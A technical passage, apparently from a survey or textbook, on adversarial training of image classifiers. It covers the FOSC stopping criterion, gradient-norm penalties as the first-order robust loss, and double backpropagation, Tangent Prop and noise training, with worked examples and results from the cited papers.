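c(δ̃) = max over δ in S of ⟨δ − δ̃, ∇xL(θ, x+δ̃, y)⟩

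FOSC is the amount the attacker could still add to the loss if the loss were linear, with the gradient it has at δ̃. For an ℓ∞ budget it equals ε‖∇xL‖₁ − ⟨δ̃, ∇xL⟩. With gradient (3, −4) and ε = 0.1, the largest possible gain is 0.7. A perturbation of (0.1, 0) gains 0.3, so FOSC is 0.4. At (0.1, −0.1) it is zero. FOSC is also zero wherever the input gradient is zero.

If the loss is concave in δ, it lies below its tangent at δ̃, so the shortfall is at most c. Strong concavity gives more. It implies both of the following, where d is the distance from δ̃ to δ*:

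- F(θ, δ*) ≤ F(θ, δ̃) + c − (μ/2)d²
- F(θ, δ̃) ≤ F(θ, δ*) − (μ/2)d²

Adding them gives μd² ≤ c, so the gradient error is at most Lθx√(c/μ).

Without concavity, a FOSC of zero shows only that the attack has reached a first-order stationary point. In the one-weight model at θ = 1.95, FOSC is zero at δ = +0.1, which is a local maximum but not the global one. FOSC is also zero at δ = 0 in the example of Liang and colleagues, where the perturbation does not increase the loss.

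The convergence theorem of Wang and colleagues assumes that the loss is smooth in weights and inputs and μ-strongly concave in the input over S. Strong concavity also makes the robust loss smooth, because δ* then moves by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the weights and cannot jump. If every attack reaches a FOSC of at most c, then over T training steps with a suitable learning rate,

average of E‖∇φ(θₜ)‖² ≤ 4σ√(LΔ/T) + 2Lθx²c/μ

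In this bound, φ is the average over the training set, σ² bounds the noise from using small batches, Δ is the initial excess loss, and L bounds how fast ∇φ changes. The first term vanishes with longer training, but the second remains. The theorem guarantees a small gradient, not a small loss. Wang and colleagues justify strong concavity by citing Sinha and colleagues, but in that work the penalty makes the problem concave, and nothing comparable makes a network's unpenalized loss concave inside a norm ball.

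FOSC was more useful as a diagnostic. Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with PGD and grouped the attacked test images by FOSC. Groups with lower FOSC had lower accuracy and higher loss. They then varied PGD's step size during training. The step sizes that gave the most robust models, ε/2 and ε/4, also gave FOSC values concentrated near zero. The distribution of losses, however, was almost the same for every step size.

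More surprisingly, strong attacks seemed to hurt early in training. Using FGSM in place of PGD for the first 20 of 120 epochs (passes through the training set) improved the final robustness, though training with FGSM throughout can collapse suddenly. This led to a schedule that stops the attack on each image once its FOSC falls to a threshold:

cₜ = max(0.5 − 0.5t/T′, 0)

Here t is the epoch. The threshold falls from 0.5 to zero by epoch T′ = 100 of 120 on CIFAR-10 and by epoch 40 of 50 on MNIST. Each attack uses at most ten PGD steps. The theorem does not justify starting with weak attacks, since its bound worsens as c grows. Wang and colleagues suggest that very hard examples early in training may inhibit the learning of useful features, but they do not test this directly.

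The next table compares the methods on the wide network of Mądry and colleagues. The last column shows results for PGD with a loss function designed by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner.

| Attack during training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 throughout | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| PGD with more steps over time | 77.43% | 57.17% | 46.06% | 42.28% |
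| FOSC schedule | 85.03% | 63.53% | 48.70% | 47.27% |

The schedule raises accuracy by 7.4 points against FGSM, 2.9 against PGD-20 and 0.5 against the Carlini–Wagner loss, but lowers clean accuracy by 2.3 points. The gain is smallest against the Carlini–Wagner loss, which the training attack did not use. AutoAttack would have been a harder test, but it appeared a year later.

### An exact attack with too large a response

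Solving the inner problem exactly does not guarantee convergence if the weights move too far before the attack is recomputed. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved that adversarial training of a linear classifier can fail to converge, even though the attack is exact because the worst perturbation has a closed form. In each round, they fix the attacked data and fully minimize the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y⟨w, x⟩) plus a penalty on the size of the weights w, instead of taking a gradient step.

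The failure can occur even with a single feature. Suppose the label y is 1 or −1, the feature equals 0.1y, and the attack budget is 0.3, so the attacker can reverse the feature's sign. With the penalty w²/2, the best weight for a feature equal to m·y is w = m for the small values of m used here.

1. Training on clean data gives w = 0.1.
2. The attacker shifts the feature to −0.2y, and retraining gives w = −0.2.
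3. The attacker now shifts the original feature the other way, to 0.4y, and retraining gives w = 0.4.
4. The attacker returns to −0.2y, and the weight alternates between −0.2 and 0.4 forever.

The robust loss at these two weights is 1.10 and 1.16. Its minimum is 1, at w = 0, where the classifier does not use a feature that the attacker controls.

Balcan and colleagues show that the same reversal happens to every feature whose average signal is weaker than the budget. The weights never converge if there are enough such features, the budget is more than twice their signal, and the weight penalty is strong enough. They also prove that the game has a unique equilibrium classifier, which puts zero weight on all these features. At an equilibrium, neither side gains by changing its choice alone. Minimizing the closed-form robust loss directly also gives a robust classifier.

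Small gradient steps behave differently on this problem. The robust loss is convex in w, so the gradient at the exact attack is a subgradient and the distance argument applies. In the one-feature example, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a new attack before every step, the weight goes from 0.1 to 0.07 to 0.043 and then stays within 0.04 of zero. The result of Balcan and colleagues is therefore consistent with Danskin's rule. It shows the risk of reusing attacked data for many weight updates, since the perturbations may no longer be the worst ones for the current weights.

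## The robust loss to first order: clean loss plus a norm of the input gradient

PGD-k computes k input gradients to approximate the worst loss on each example. When the budget is small, one is enough, because over a small ball around x the loss is nearly linear in the input:

φ(θ) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + ε‖∇xL(θ, x, y)‖*

where ‖·‖* is the dual norm of the norm that defines the budget. The second term is a gradient penalty.

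### Deriving the penalty

Write g for the input gradient at the clean input x. The derivation has three steps:

1. A first-order Taylor expansion gives L(θ, x+δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + ⟨g, δ⟩.
2. The clean loss does not depend on δ, so the attacker only has to maximize ⟨g, δ⟩ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.
3. By the definition of the dual norm, that maximum is ε‖g‖*.

Only step 1 is an approximation. If the linear function stays within r of the true loss everywhere in S, then its maximum is within r of φ(θ). If the loss is differentiable at x, r shrinks faster than ε, so unless g is zero, the error becomes negligible relative to the penalty as ε shrinks. How small ε must be depends on the curvature of the loss, which a later section covers.

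Danskin's theorem gives the same term when we differentiate with respect to the budget ε instead of the weights. The attacker chooses a direction u in the unit ball, and the loss is F(ε, u) = L(θ, x+εu, y). At ε = 0 every u gives the clean loss, so every u is a maximizer. By Danskin's theorem, the slope of the robust loss as ε increases from zero is therefore the maximum of ⟨g, u⟩ over the unit ball, which is ‖g‖*. The penalty is ε times this slope.

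For an ℓp budget with p strictly between 1 and infinity, Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, give the maximizing perturbation in closed form. With 1/p + 1/q = 1 it is

δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1)

For p = 2 the exponent is 1 and δ points along the gradient. As p grows the exponent falls to 0, so every coordinate with a nonzero gradient moves by the full ε. As p approaches 1 the exponent grows without limit and the attacker spends the whole budget on the coordinate with the steepest slope. For the input gradient (3, −4, 0) and ε = 0.1, the three standard budgets give:

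| Norm of the budget | Worst δ | Dual norm of the gradient | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (0.1, −0.1, anything from −0.1 to 0.1) | ℓ1: 3 + 4 + 0 = 7 | 0.7 |
| ℓ2 | (0.06, −0.08, 0) | ℓ2: √(9 + 16) = 5 | 0.5 |
| ℓ1 | (0, −0.1, 0) | ℓ∞: 4 | 0.4 |

The ℓ∞ row is the FGSM step. The third coordinate of the perturbation can take any value within the budget because the slope there is zero, and FGSM leaves that coordinate unchanged by setting sign(0) = 0. Any other allowed value would raise the linearized loss by the same 0.7, but could give a different weight gradient. In the terms of Danskin's theorem, the maximizer is not unique, so the ℓ1 penalty has a kink wherever a coordinate of the input gradient passes through zero. The ℓ2 penalty has a kink only where the whole input gradient is zero.

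Signs matter in the ℓ1 row. The special case that Lyu and colleagues give for p = 1 omits the absolute value and the sign, so taken literally it would select the coordinate with slope 3 and raise the loss by only 0.3.

In the one-weight model at θ = 1, the clean loss is 1 and the input gradient is 2(θ − 2)θ = −2. The approximation gives 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.20, and the exact robust loss is 1.21. The linear expansion leaves out the other 0.01, which is the square of the 0.1 that the attacker adds to the error.

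### Who stated it

Three groups derived versions of this result between 2015 and 2018, though the idea of the penalty is older. *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization* (2016) credits Goodfellow and colleagues, and also Shixiang Gu and Luca Rigazio, with suggesting the penalty for deep networks in 2014. According to the paper, they had trouble differentiating the input gradient with respect to the weights and turned to approximations. The next section explains how to compute this derivative.

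Lyu and colleagues gave the general formula, clean loss plus ε times the dual norm of the input gradient, for any ℓp budget. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun had trained networks with an input-gradient penalty in 1991, though Lyu and colleagues believed theirs was the first general method to use one in complex models. In their experiments, they perturbed each input with the closed-form δ and minimized the loss there, rather than minimizing the penalty itself. They preferred the ℓ2 budget, arguing that the ℓ1 penalty treats directions in input space unequally and the ℓ∞ penalty restrains only one coordinate of the gradient.

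In the same month, *Understanding Adversarial Training* (Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, 2015) arrived at the linearized inner problem through robust optimization, which seeks decisions that hold up under the worst-case error in the data. Robust optimization already had exact results of this kind for linear models. If an adversary may add any matrix Δ with Frobenius norm at most γ to a data matrix A, the largest value of ‖(A+Δ)w − b‖₂ is ‖Aw − b‖₂ + γ‖w‖₂. No approximation is needed because the loss is a norm of the error (A+Δ)w − b, which changes linearly with Δ.

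For networks, Shaham and colleagues took one ascent step on the input and one descent step on the weights, and showed that FGSM is the ascent step for an ℓ∞ budget. They described the result as a gradient penalty only for the case where the attacker must keep the input on the smooth surface that the data occupy. The penalty then applies to the part of the input gradient along that surface.

Their experiment compared the three budgets in the table. They collected 1,203 perturbed MNIST digits that fooled an ordinary network, some with a single pixel changed. They then trained new networks against each kind of perturbation. The new networks classified 34% of these digits correctly after ℓ1 training, 77% after ℓ2 training and 80% after ℓ∞ training. This is a weak test, since the perturbations were aimed at a different network. The new networks also resisted FGSM attacks on their own gradients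 better than the ordinary one did, but one-step training prepares a network specifically for FGSM.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, stated the approximation as a lemma and tested it. They also worked out what it implies for a common variant of adversarial training that averages the clean loss and the attacked loss. To first order,

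½L + ½(L + ε‖g‖*) = L + (ε/2)‖g‖*

so mixing in clean examples halves the penalty.

If this equivalence holds in practice, training on attacked images and training with the matching penalty should produce networks that behave alike. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with ℓ1 and ℓ2 gradient penalties, with one-step ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, and with seven-step PGD, each at many strengths. At each strength, the penalty and the matching one-step attack gave nearly the same gradient norms, accuracy and vulnerability. All five methods, including PGD, had nearly the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. The average gradient norm almost determined how vulnerable a network was, regardless of training method.

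The vulnerability measurements used perturbations of 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. The linear approximation should be accurate at that size, so the result does not show what happens at the usual budget.

### Squared and unsquared norms

Many gradient penalties square the norm, as Drucker and LeCun did. An attacker with a fixed budget corresponds to the unsquared norm. The squared norm corresponds to an attacker who may go any distance but pays λ‖δ‖² for it, as in the method of Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi. To first order this attacker maximizes ⟨g, δ⟩ − λ‖δ‖². The best perturbation has length ‖g‖*/(2λ), and the maximum is

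‖g‖*² / (4λ)

With the gradient (3, −4, 0), ℓ2 distances and λ = 25, the attacker moves the input by 0.1, which raises the loss by 0.5. Subtracting the penalty of 0.25 leaves a net gain of 0.25.

The derivative of the squared norm is proportional to the norm, so a squared penalty acts strongly on examples with large input gradients and hardly at all on the rest. An unsquared penalty pushes small and large gradient norms down equally hard. A network trained with the squared penalty can therefore have small but nonzero gradients on many examples, and the unsquared penalty would have kept reducing their combined first-order risk.

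The squared norm also appears in a second-order version of the formula. Lyu and colleagues extended the expansion to second order for ℓ2 budgets and replaced the Hessian of the loss with ggᵀ, which adds (ε²/2)‖g‖₂² to the penalty. For cross-entropy and a ReLU network, this replacement is correct on average if the labels are drawn from the model's predicted probabilities, but it can be far off for the true label of a single image.

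### The loss gradient and the Jacobian

The Jacobian of a classifier is the matrix of derivatives of its class scores with respect to the input. Some methods penalize its size instead of the loss gradient, which has the advantage of needing no labels. For cross-entropy the two are related by

∇xL = Σₖ pₖ(∇xfₖ − ∇xf_c)

where fₖ is the score of class k, pₖ is the probability that the model gives to class k, and c is the correct class. If the model is nearly certain of the correct class, every other pₖ is close to zero, and the loss gradient is close to zero however large the Jacobian is.

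Suppose a two-class model gives the correct class a lead of 2 in score, and the gradient of this lead has ℓ1 norm 7. The loss is ln(1 + e⁻²), and its input gradient has ℓ1 norm 7/(1 + e²) = 0.83. Multiplying both scores by 5 raises the lead to 10 and its gradient norm to 35, but reduces the norm of the loss gradient to 35/(1 + e¹⁰) = 0.0016. If the scores are linear, an ℓ∞ attacker with budget 0.1 can remove 35% of the lead both before and after the change. The model makes the same decision on every input, so it is exactly as robust as before, even though the loss-gradient penalty has fallen by a factor of about 500 and a Jacobian penalty would have risen.

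Training can exploit this by raising the model's confidence, which also made DDi look robust on text. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, found the same effect in an ordinary ResNet-50, tested on 10,000 ImageNet photographs under an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The network withstood a ten-step PGD attack on 0.25% of them. On those images the loss gradient had an average ℓ1 norm of 0.03, compared with 3,021 on the images where the attack succeeded. AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to zero, so successful perturbations existed for those images too, and PGD had missed them because the gradients were tiny.

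Lyu and colleagues saw the dependence on confidence as a benefit, because the penalty has little effect on examples the model already classifies well. That is reasonable when the model's confidence comes from the example being far from any decision boundary. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tried the cross-Lipschitz regularizer of Matthias Hein and Maksym Andriushchenko, which penalizes differences between the gradients of the class scores and does not depend on confidence in this way. At high strengths, it gave a clearly worse trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability than the loss-gradient penalties.

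### A budget for the whole dataset

The robust loss gives every example its own budget ε. One can instead let the attacker change the data distribution as a whole, within a Wasserstein ball of radius ε. The Wasserstein distance of order r is the smallest possible value of

(average of ‖δ‖^r)^(1/r)

over all ways of moving the data from one distribution to the other. The attacker may therefore move some examples a long way if others stay near their original positions.

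The first-order effect follows from the per-example result. Moving example i by a length tᵢ in its worst direction raises its loss by about tᵢ‖gᵢ‖*, where gᵢ is its input gradient. The attacker maximizes the average of these gains while keeping the average of tᵢ^r at or below ε^r. Hölder's inequality gives the answer, with 1/r + 1/s = 1:

average loss under attack ≈ average clean loss + ε · (average of ‖gᵢ‖*^s)^(1/s)

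The penalty is an average of order s of the gradient norms. The best lengths tᵢ are proportional to ‖gᵢ‖*^(s−1), so for s > 1 the attacker moves the examples with the steepest losses furthest. Take two examples with gradient norms 1 and 7, and ε = 0.1:

| Order r of the distance | Average of the gradient norms | Distances moved | Rise in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | Plain mean: 4 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.4 |
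| 2 | Root mean square: 5 | 0.02 and 0.14 | 0.5 |
| 1 | Largest: 7 | 0 and 0.2 | 0.7 |

The first row is the ordinary robust loss, which limits each example's perturbation separately. A smaller r gives the attacker more freedom and makes the penalty depend more on the most sensitive examples.

Rui Gao, Xi Chen and Anton Kleywegt connected Wasserstein robustness with gradient-norm penalties in 2017. In *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems* (2020), Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues proved a version for V(ε), the smallest worst-case loss that any choice of weights can achieve. Under their conditions, the slope of V at ε = 0 is the order-s average above, computed at weights that minimize the clean loss. If several weight vectors minimize it, the slope is the smallest of their averages.

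The theorem requires r strictly between 1 and infinity. The input gradient must exist, vary continuously with the input and the weights, and grow no faster than the (r−1)th power of the input's length. The best weights for small budgets must also approach the best clean weights. The norm applied to the gradient must be strictly convex, meaning that the midpoint between two different vectors of norm 1 has norm below 1. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms fail that condition, so the theorem covers ℓ2 perturbations but not the ℓ∞ perturbations used in most adversarial training.

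The theorem also implies that the defender gains nothing to first order by adjusting the weights to the attacker, which is the envelope theorem applied to the defender. In the one-weight model the best clean weight is θ = 2, where the input gradient is zero, so V has slope zero at ε = 0. The exact value is V(ε) = 4ε² for any budget below 1, so the loss of 0.04 at ε = 0.1 is entirely second-order.

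Bartl and colleagues propose the order-s average as a measure of a trained network's robustness because it doesn't depend on the architecture or any attack algorithm. But it has the same weakness as the penalty. A network that is overconfident on the measured data has small loss gradients there, so it scores well, as the ResNet-50 did on the images where PGD failed.

### Does the ℓ1 gradient norm grow with image size?

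If the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient sets the damage from a small ℓ∞ attack, the damage should depend on the number of inputs d, since the norm has one term per input. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the damage to a linear model grows in proportion to d when the average size of the weights stays the same. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues pointed out that the average size shrinks as d grows, because standard initialization gives a unit's weights a variance inversely proportional to its number of inputs, to keep the size of its output steady. A typical weight therefore has size 1/√d, and the ℓ1 norm of d such weights is about d × 1/√d = √d.

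A 32 × 32 colour image has d = 3,072 inputs, so √d is about 55. A 224 × 224 image has 150,528, so √d is about 388. With the same budget per pixel, the attacker can move the output of a single unit seven times as far on the larger image. Randomly changing every input by +ε or −ε would move the output by only about ε at either size.

The growth is the same for other ℓp budgets that allow the same typical change per pixel. Such a budget scales as d^(1/p), and the ℓq norm of the gradient scales as d^(1/q − 1/2). Since 1/p + 1/q = 1, the product of the budget and the norm scales as √d for every p.

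Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extended the argument to deep ReLU networks by counting paths. The derivative of a class score with respect to one input is a sum over all paths from that input to the score, where each path contributes the product of its weights if all its ReLU units are on. They assume the following:

- Each ReLU unit is off half of the time, independently of the weights.
- The network consists of layers, and no path passes through the same layer twice.
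- Each weight has mean zero and variance 2 divided by the number of inputs of its unit.
- Weights in different layers are independent, and two weights into the same unit are uncorrelated.
- Every input has the same collection of unit sizes along its paths to the output. Fully connected networks meet this condition exactly, and convolutional ones nearly do.

With one hidden layer of n units, n paths lead from an input to the score. The squared contribution of each path averages (2/d × ½) × (2/n × ½) = 1/(dn). The cross terms average to zero, so the squared derivative averages n × 1/(dn) = 1/d. The width cancels, as does the width of every further layer. Each derivative therefore has a typical size of 1/√d whatever the architecture, and the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient grows as √d.

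The proof applies only to randomly initialized networks, because training makes the weights depend on each other and on the data. To check trained networks, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels. They trained networks with equal numbers of weights on each size. The average ℓ1 gradient norm still grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability grew with it. Clean accuracy was the same at every size.

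The larger images contain no new information, so the growth cannot come from a harder task. It is also avoidable. A network that works well on the small image can be adapted to the larger one by giving each of the four copies of a pixel a quarter of the original weight, which leaves the score and the ℓ1 gradient norm unchanged. Ordinary training did not find such a solution, but PGD training came close. As PGD training got stronger, the slope of the gradient norm against √d shrank and eventually disappeared, and the accuracy–vulnerability trade-off became the same at all four sizes.

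Simon-Gabriel and colleagues list further limits. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and which most modern networks use, violate the assumption about the variance of the weights. So does average pooling, which replaces a block of a units by their mean and should shrink the gradients by a factor of √a. Trained networks with average pooling were more robust, but less so than the theory predicts, with gradients about ten times as large as at initialization. Gradient norms were also much larger on test images than on training images, and the difference grew as √d. A small penalty on the training set therefore does not guarantee small gradients on new images.

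The most serious objection concerns BatchNorm, which every network in the CIFAR-10 comparison of penalties and attacks used. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, call it a confounding factor that made the analysis at initialization appear to hold after training. Under an ℓ∞ PGD attack, an eight-layer network classified 52.9% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly without BatchNorm and 35.7% with it, although its clean accuracy was slightly higher with BatchNorm. When Galloway and colleagues removed BatchNorm and added weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, the relationship between vulnerability and input dimension disappeared. They conclude that no inherent relationship exists.

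Their result is compatible with the PGD experiments, in which stronger regularization also removed the growth. The two groups disagree about whether the growth is a property of neural networks in general or of a particular way of training them. ImageNet measurements by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues favour the second explanation. At the same image size, the average ℓ1 gradient norm was 3,013 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 57 for an adversarially trained one. For Swin-B, a vision transformer and thus a more recent type of network, it was 3,892 with ordinary training and 37 with adversarial training.

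## Training on the penalty: double backpropagation, tangent propagation and finite differences

The first-order form of the robust loss, L + ε‖∇xL‖*, requires no search for the worst perturbation, but gradient descent still needs the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights. Because the loss contains a derivative, computing that gradient means differentiating a derivative. Software can do this exactly by running backpropagation twice, or approximately by comparing the loss at two nearby inputs. The approximate method is a form of one-step adversarial training.

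### Backpropagation through backpropagation

Running backpropagation twice is called double backpropagation. In the one-weight model at θ = 1, with x = 1, y = 2 and ε = 0.1, it goes as follows:

1. The forward pass computes the output θx = 1, the error e = θx − y = −1 and the clean loss e² = 1.
2. The backward pass continues to the input. The loss changes at rate 2e = −2 per unit of output, and the output changes at rate θ = 1 per unit of input, so the input gradient is g = 2eθ = −2.
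3. The penalized loss is 1 + 0.1 × |−2| = 1.2.
4. A second backward pass differentiates this number with respect to θ.

In step 4, the weight enters g = 2eθ twice, as the factor θ from the backward pass and inside the error e from the forward pass. When θ rises, the factor changes g at rate 2e = −2 and the error changes it at rate 2θx = +2. These cancel, so the penalty adds nothing to the gradient here, and the gradient of the penalized loss equals the clean gradient, −2.00. A program that treated e as a constant would miss the second contribution and return −1.80. The second backward pass therefore has to run back through the first backward pass and then the forward pass, and the software has to store the intermediate results of both.

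By a direct count, a training step with double backpropagation takes four passes through the network: one forward, one backward to the input, and a final backward pass that counts as two because it is twice as long. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count five, perhaps because they include a separate backward pass for the clean loss. Ordinary training takes two passes per step, and adversarial training with PGD-3 takes eight, two for each attack step and two for the weight update. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues timed all three methods with the vision transformer Swin-B on eight V100 GPUs.

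| Training method | Passes | Seconds per batch | Time relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 0.749 | 1 |
| Gradient penalty | 5 | 1.848 | 2.47 |
| PGD-3 | 8 | 2.943 | 3.93 |

Counting passes gives predicted ratios of 2.5 and 4, close to the measured ones. Training with the penalty takes 37% less time than PGD-3 training. The saving would be larger against PGD-7, which needs 16 passes, and would disappear against one-step training, which needs four. Penalties on the curvature of the loss take longer. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, put their training time at about four times that of ordinary training.

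Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues minimized 0.8 times the clean loss plus 1.2 times ε‖∇xL‖₁, with ε = 4/255. They divided ε by 0.225 because the network receives pixels that have been divided by their standard deviation. The penalty's weight relative to the clean loss is 1.5 times its weight in the first-order formula.

### Drucker and Le Cun: the gradient as a second network

The technique is much older than research on adversarial examples. In *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, Drucker and Le Cun (1991) wanted a classifier to do better on characters outside its training set. They reasoned that small changes in the input should barely change the output, so they added a second term to the ordinary loss:

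E(θ) = L(θ, x, y) + (λ/2)‖∇xL(θ, x, y)‖₂²

The backward pass that computes ∇xL is a network. It takes the error at the output, applies the same weights in reverse order, and multiplies the signal at each unit by the slope of that unit's activation function. If we attach it to the end of the first network, the penalty becomes a loss on the output of one longer network, and ordinary backpropagation can differentiate it. Each weight occurs once in each half, and its two gradient contributions add up, as they did for θ above.

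Drucker and Le Cun reported that the method improved generalization in character recognition, but they did not test it against an attacker. Their formulas covered networks with a single hidden layer. In *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, Etmann (2019) noted that there was still no general description of the required derivatives. By then, automatic differentiation could compute them without explicit formulas.

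### Tangent Prop: flattening chosen directions

Around the same time, Simard, Victorri and colleagues, in *Tangent Prop*, penalized the slope only along directions that a person had selected. A handwritten 3 is still a 3 after a small rotation, so the classifier's output should have zero derivative with respect to the angle. To find the matching direction in pixel space, they rotated the image by a tiny angle, took the difference from the original, and divided it by the angle. The result is the tangent vector t of that rotation. If J is the Jacobian of the network's outputs, the training objective is

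E + μ Σᵢ ‖J tᵢ‖²

with one term for each transformation. The full method also allows a nonzero target for the derivative, when the designer knows how the output should change.

One forward pass through a linearized copy of the network computes the product J t, without a backward pass to the input. The copy takes t as its input, and each of its units multiplies its signal by the slope of its activation function. Training then backpropagates through the network and its copy together. Each tangent vector requires one additional forward and one additional backward pass. Six vectors are enough for all small linear distortions of an image, including shifts, rotations and changes of scale.

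Simard and colleagues argued that training on distorted copies of each image makes backpropagation inefficient, because the copies are so similar to the originals that each adds little information. They compared this approach with a penalty on a function with three plateaus. One network trained on nine points spread over the plateaus. The other trained on three points, one per plateau, with a penalty that pushed the slope at each point towards zero. The penalized network reached stable performance after 1,300 sweeps through its data, compared with 8,000 for the network with more points. Its sweeps also took less computation, with six forward propagations instead of nine, so the total speed-up was about tenfold. In a second experiment, on 480 small images of digits, they used training sets of 10 to 320 images and tangent vectors for horizontal and vertical shifts. The penalty gave better generalization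 than ordinary backpropagation.

These are tiny problems, and the later chapter *Transformation invariance in pattern recognition* by Simard, Le Cun and colleagues (1998) reported that few experiments existed. It recommended giving the network spare capacity, because the invariance constraint is very strong. It also recommended training with one tangent vector per image, alternating between vectors, because this converges faster than using all of an image's vectors together.

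Tangent Prop offers little protection against an attacker. The digit images had 16 × 16 pixels, so its penalty on six tangent vectors flattens the output along at most six of 256 independent directions, and an attacker can use any of the others.

### Bishop: noise flattens random directions

Noise added to the inputs during training also acts as a gradient penalty, as Bishop (1995) proved in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*. Tikhonov regularization is the general name for penalties on squared derivatives. Let the noise have mean zero and variance η² in each input coordinate, independently of the others. For a network with a single output f(x) and squared error, a second-order Taylor expansion of f gives

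average of (f(x+noise) − y)² ≈ (f(x) − y)² + η² Σᵢ [(∂f/∂xᵢ)² + (f(x) − y) ∂²f/∂xᵢ²]

The first-order terms disappear because the noise has mean zero. Bishop's printed formula has only half of the last term, which does not affect his conclusion. The last term can be arbitrarily negative, but Bishop showed that it can be dropped. At the minimum, a flexible enough network outputs the average target for each input, up to a correction of order η², so the errors f(x) − y average to nearly zero. That leaves the clean error plus η² times the squared length of the output's gradient.

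The result assumes small noise, a large dataset and a flexible network. It leads to a method that trains without noise by minimizing the clean error plus the penalty. Bishop also described a third option, which is to train without the penalty and then correct the weights with a formula that uses the Hessian of the error with respect to the weights.

Bishop's penalty applies to the gradient of the output, whereas the formula from Danskin's theorem uses the gradient of the loss. In the one-weight model the noisy loss is exactly (θ − 2)² + η²θ². At θ = 2 the error is zero, so the loss gradient is zero, but the noise penalty with η = 0.1 is 0.04. The noisy loss is lowest at θ = 1.98, while the robust loss with ε = 0.1 is still lowest at θ = 2. For cross-entropy with a sigmoid output p, Bishop's penalty is proportional to p(1−p) times the squared gradient of the score. Like the loss gradient,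 it shrinks as the model becomes confident.

### Chosen, random and worst directions

The three penalties measure the slope of the network along different directions. Suppose an output has gradient (3, −4) with respect to two input coordinates, and the input moves a distance of 0.1.

| Direction of the change | Method that penalizes it | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen: (1, 0) | Tangent Prop | 0.3 |
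| Chosen: (0.8, 0.6) | Tangent Prop | 0 |
| Random | Training with noise | 0.35 (root mean square) |
| Worst: (0.6, −0.8) | ℓ2 gradient penalty | 0.5 |

The second row shows the weakness of chosen directions. The output is steep, but it happens to be level in the chosen direction, so the penalty is zero. A random direction always picks up part of the slope, but that part shrinks as the number of inputs d grows. The root-mean-square change in output from a random step is only 1/√d of the change from the worst step of the same length. For an MNIST digit with 784 pixels, that is 1/28. The noise penalty and the squared ℓ2 penalty are both proportional to the squared length of a gradient, but for steps of equal length the noise penalty is 784 times weaker. This fits Goodfellow and colleagues' finding that random noise did almost nothing against their attack.

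### One-step adversarial training as a finite difference

Let M be the matrix of mixed second derivatives of the clean loss, with one row per weight and one column per input coordinate. It gives the rate at which the weight gradient changes as the input moves. For an ℓ∞ budget, the FGSM perturbation is δ = ε·sign(g), where g is the input gradient. The derivative of ‖g‖₁ with respect to g is sign(g), so where no coordinate of g is zero, the chain rule gives

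∇θ(L + ε‖g‖₁) = ∇θL(θ, x, y) + M·ε·sign(g) = ∇θL(θ, x, y) + Mδ

One-step adversarial training uses the weight gradient at x+δ instead. If the loss is smooth, a Taylor expansion in the input gives

∇θL(θ, x+δ, y) = ∇θL(θ, x, y) + Mδ + terms of order ε²

The two gradients therefore agree up to terms of order ε². Double backpropagation computes Mδ exactly, while one-step adversarial training approximates it by a finite difference in the direction of the attack, subtracting the weight gradient at x from the weight gradient at x+δ.

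For any norm, Danskin's theorem lets us hold the best δ of the linearized problem fixed and differentiate L + ⟨g, δ⟩ in θ, which gives ∇θL + Mδ. Exact double backpropagation can therefore treat δ as a constant, as long as it differentiates g. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) defines double backpropagation this way, as the gradient of an inner product between an input gradient and a fixed vector v.

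In the one-weight model at θ = 1, the penalized loss has gradient −2.00 and the loss at the FGSM input has gradient −1.98. The difference is 2θε² = 0.02. The penalty contributes nothing to the gradient at θ = 1, so θ = 1.5, where the clean gradient is −1, is a better test.

| Budget ε | Gradient of the penalized loss | Gradient at the FGSM input | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.2 | −1.17 | 0.03 |
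| 0.05 | −1.1 | −1.0925 | 0.0075 |
| 0.01 | −1.02 | −1.0197 | 0.0003 |

Halving ε halves the penalty's contribution and cuts the difference to a quarter. In the expansion, the largest effect of adversarial training is the gradient penalty, and the curvature of the loss in the input enters at the next order in ε. Mehrpanah and colleagues are therefore only partly right to classify adversarial training as a finite-difference estimate of curvature.

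The agreement holds for one training step at given weights. Over a whole run, a model trained with one-step attacks can suddenly lose its robustness, and the higher-order terms then matter a great deal.

### Why ReLU networks make the second pass unreliable

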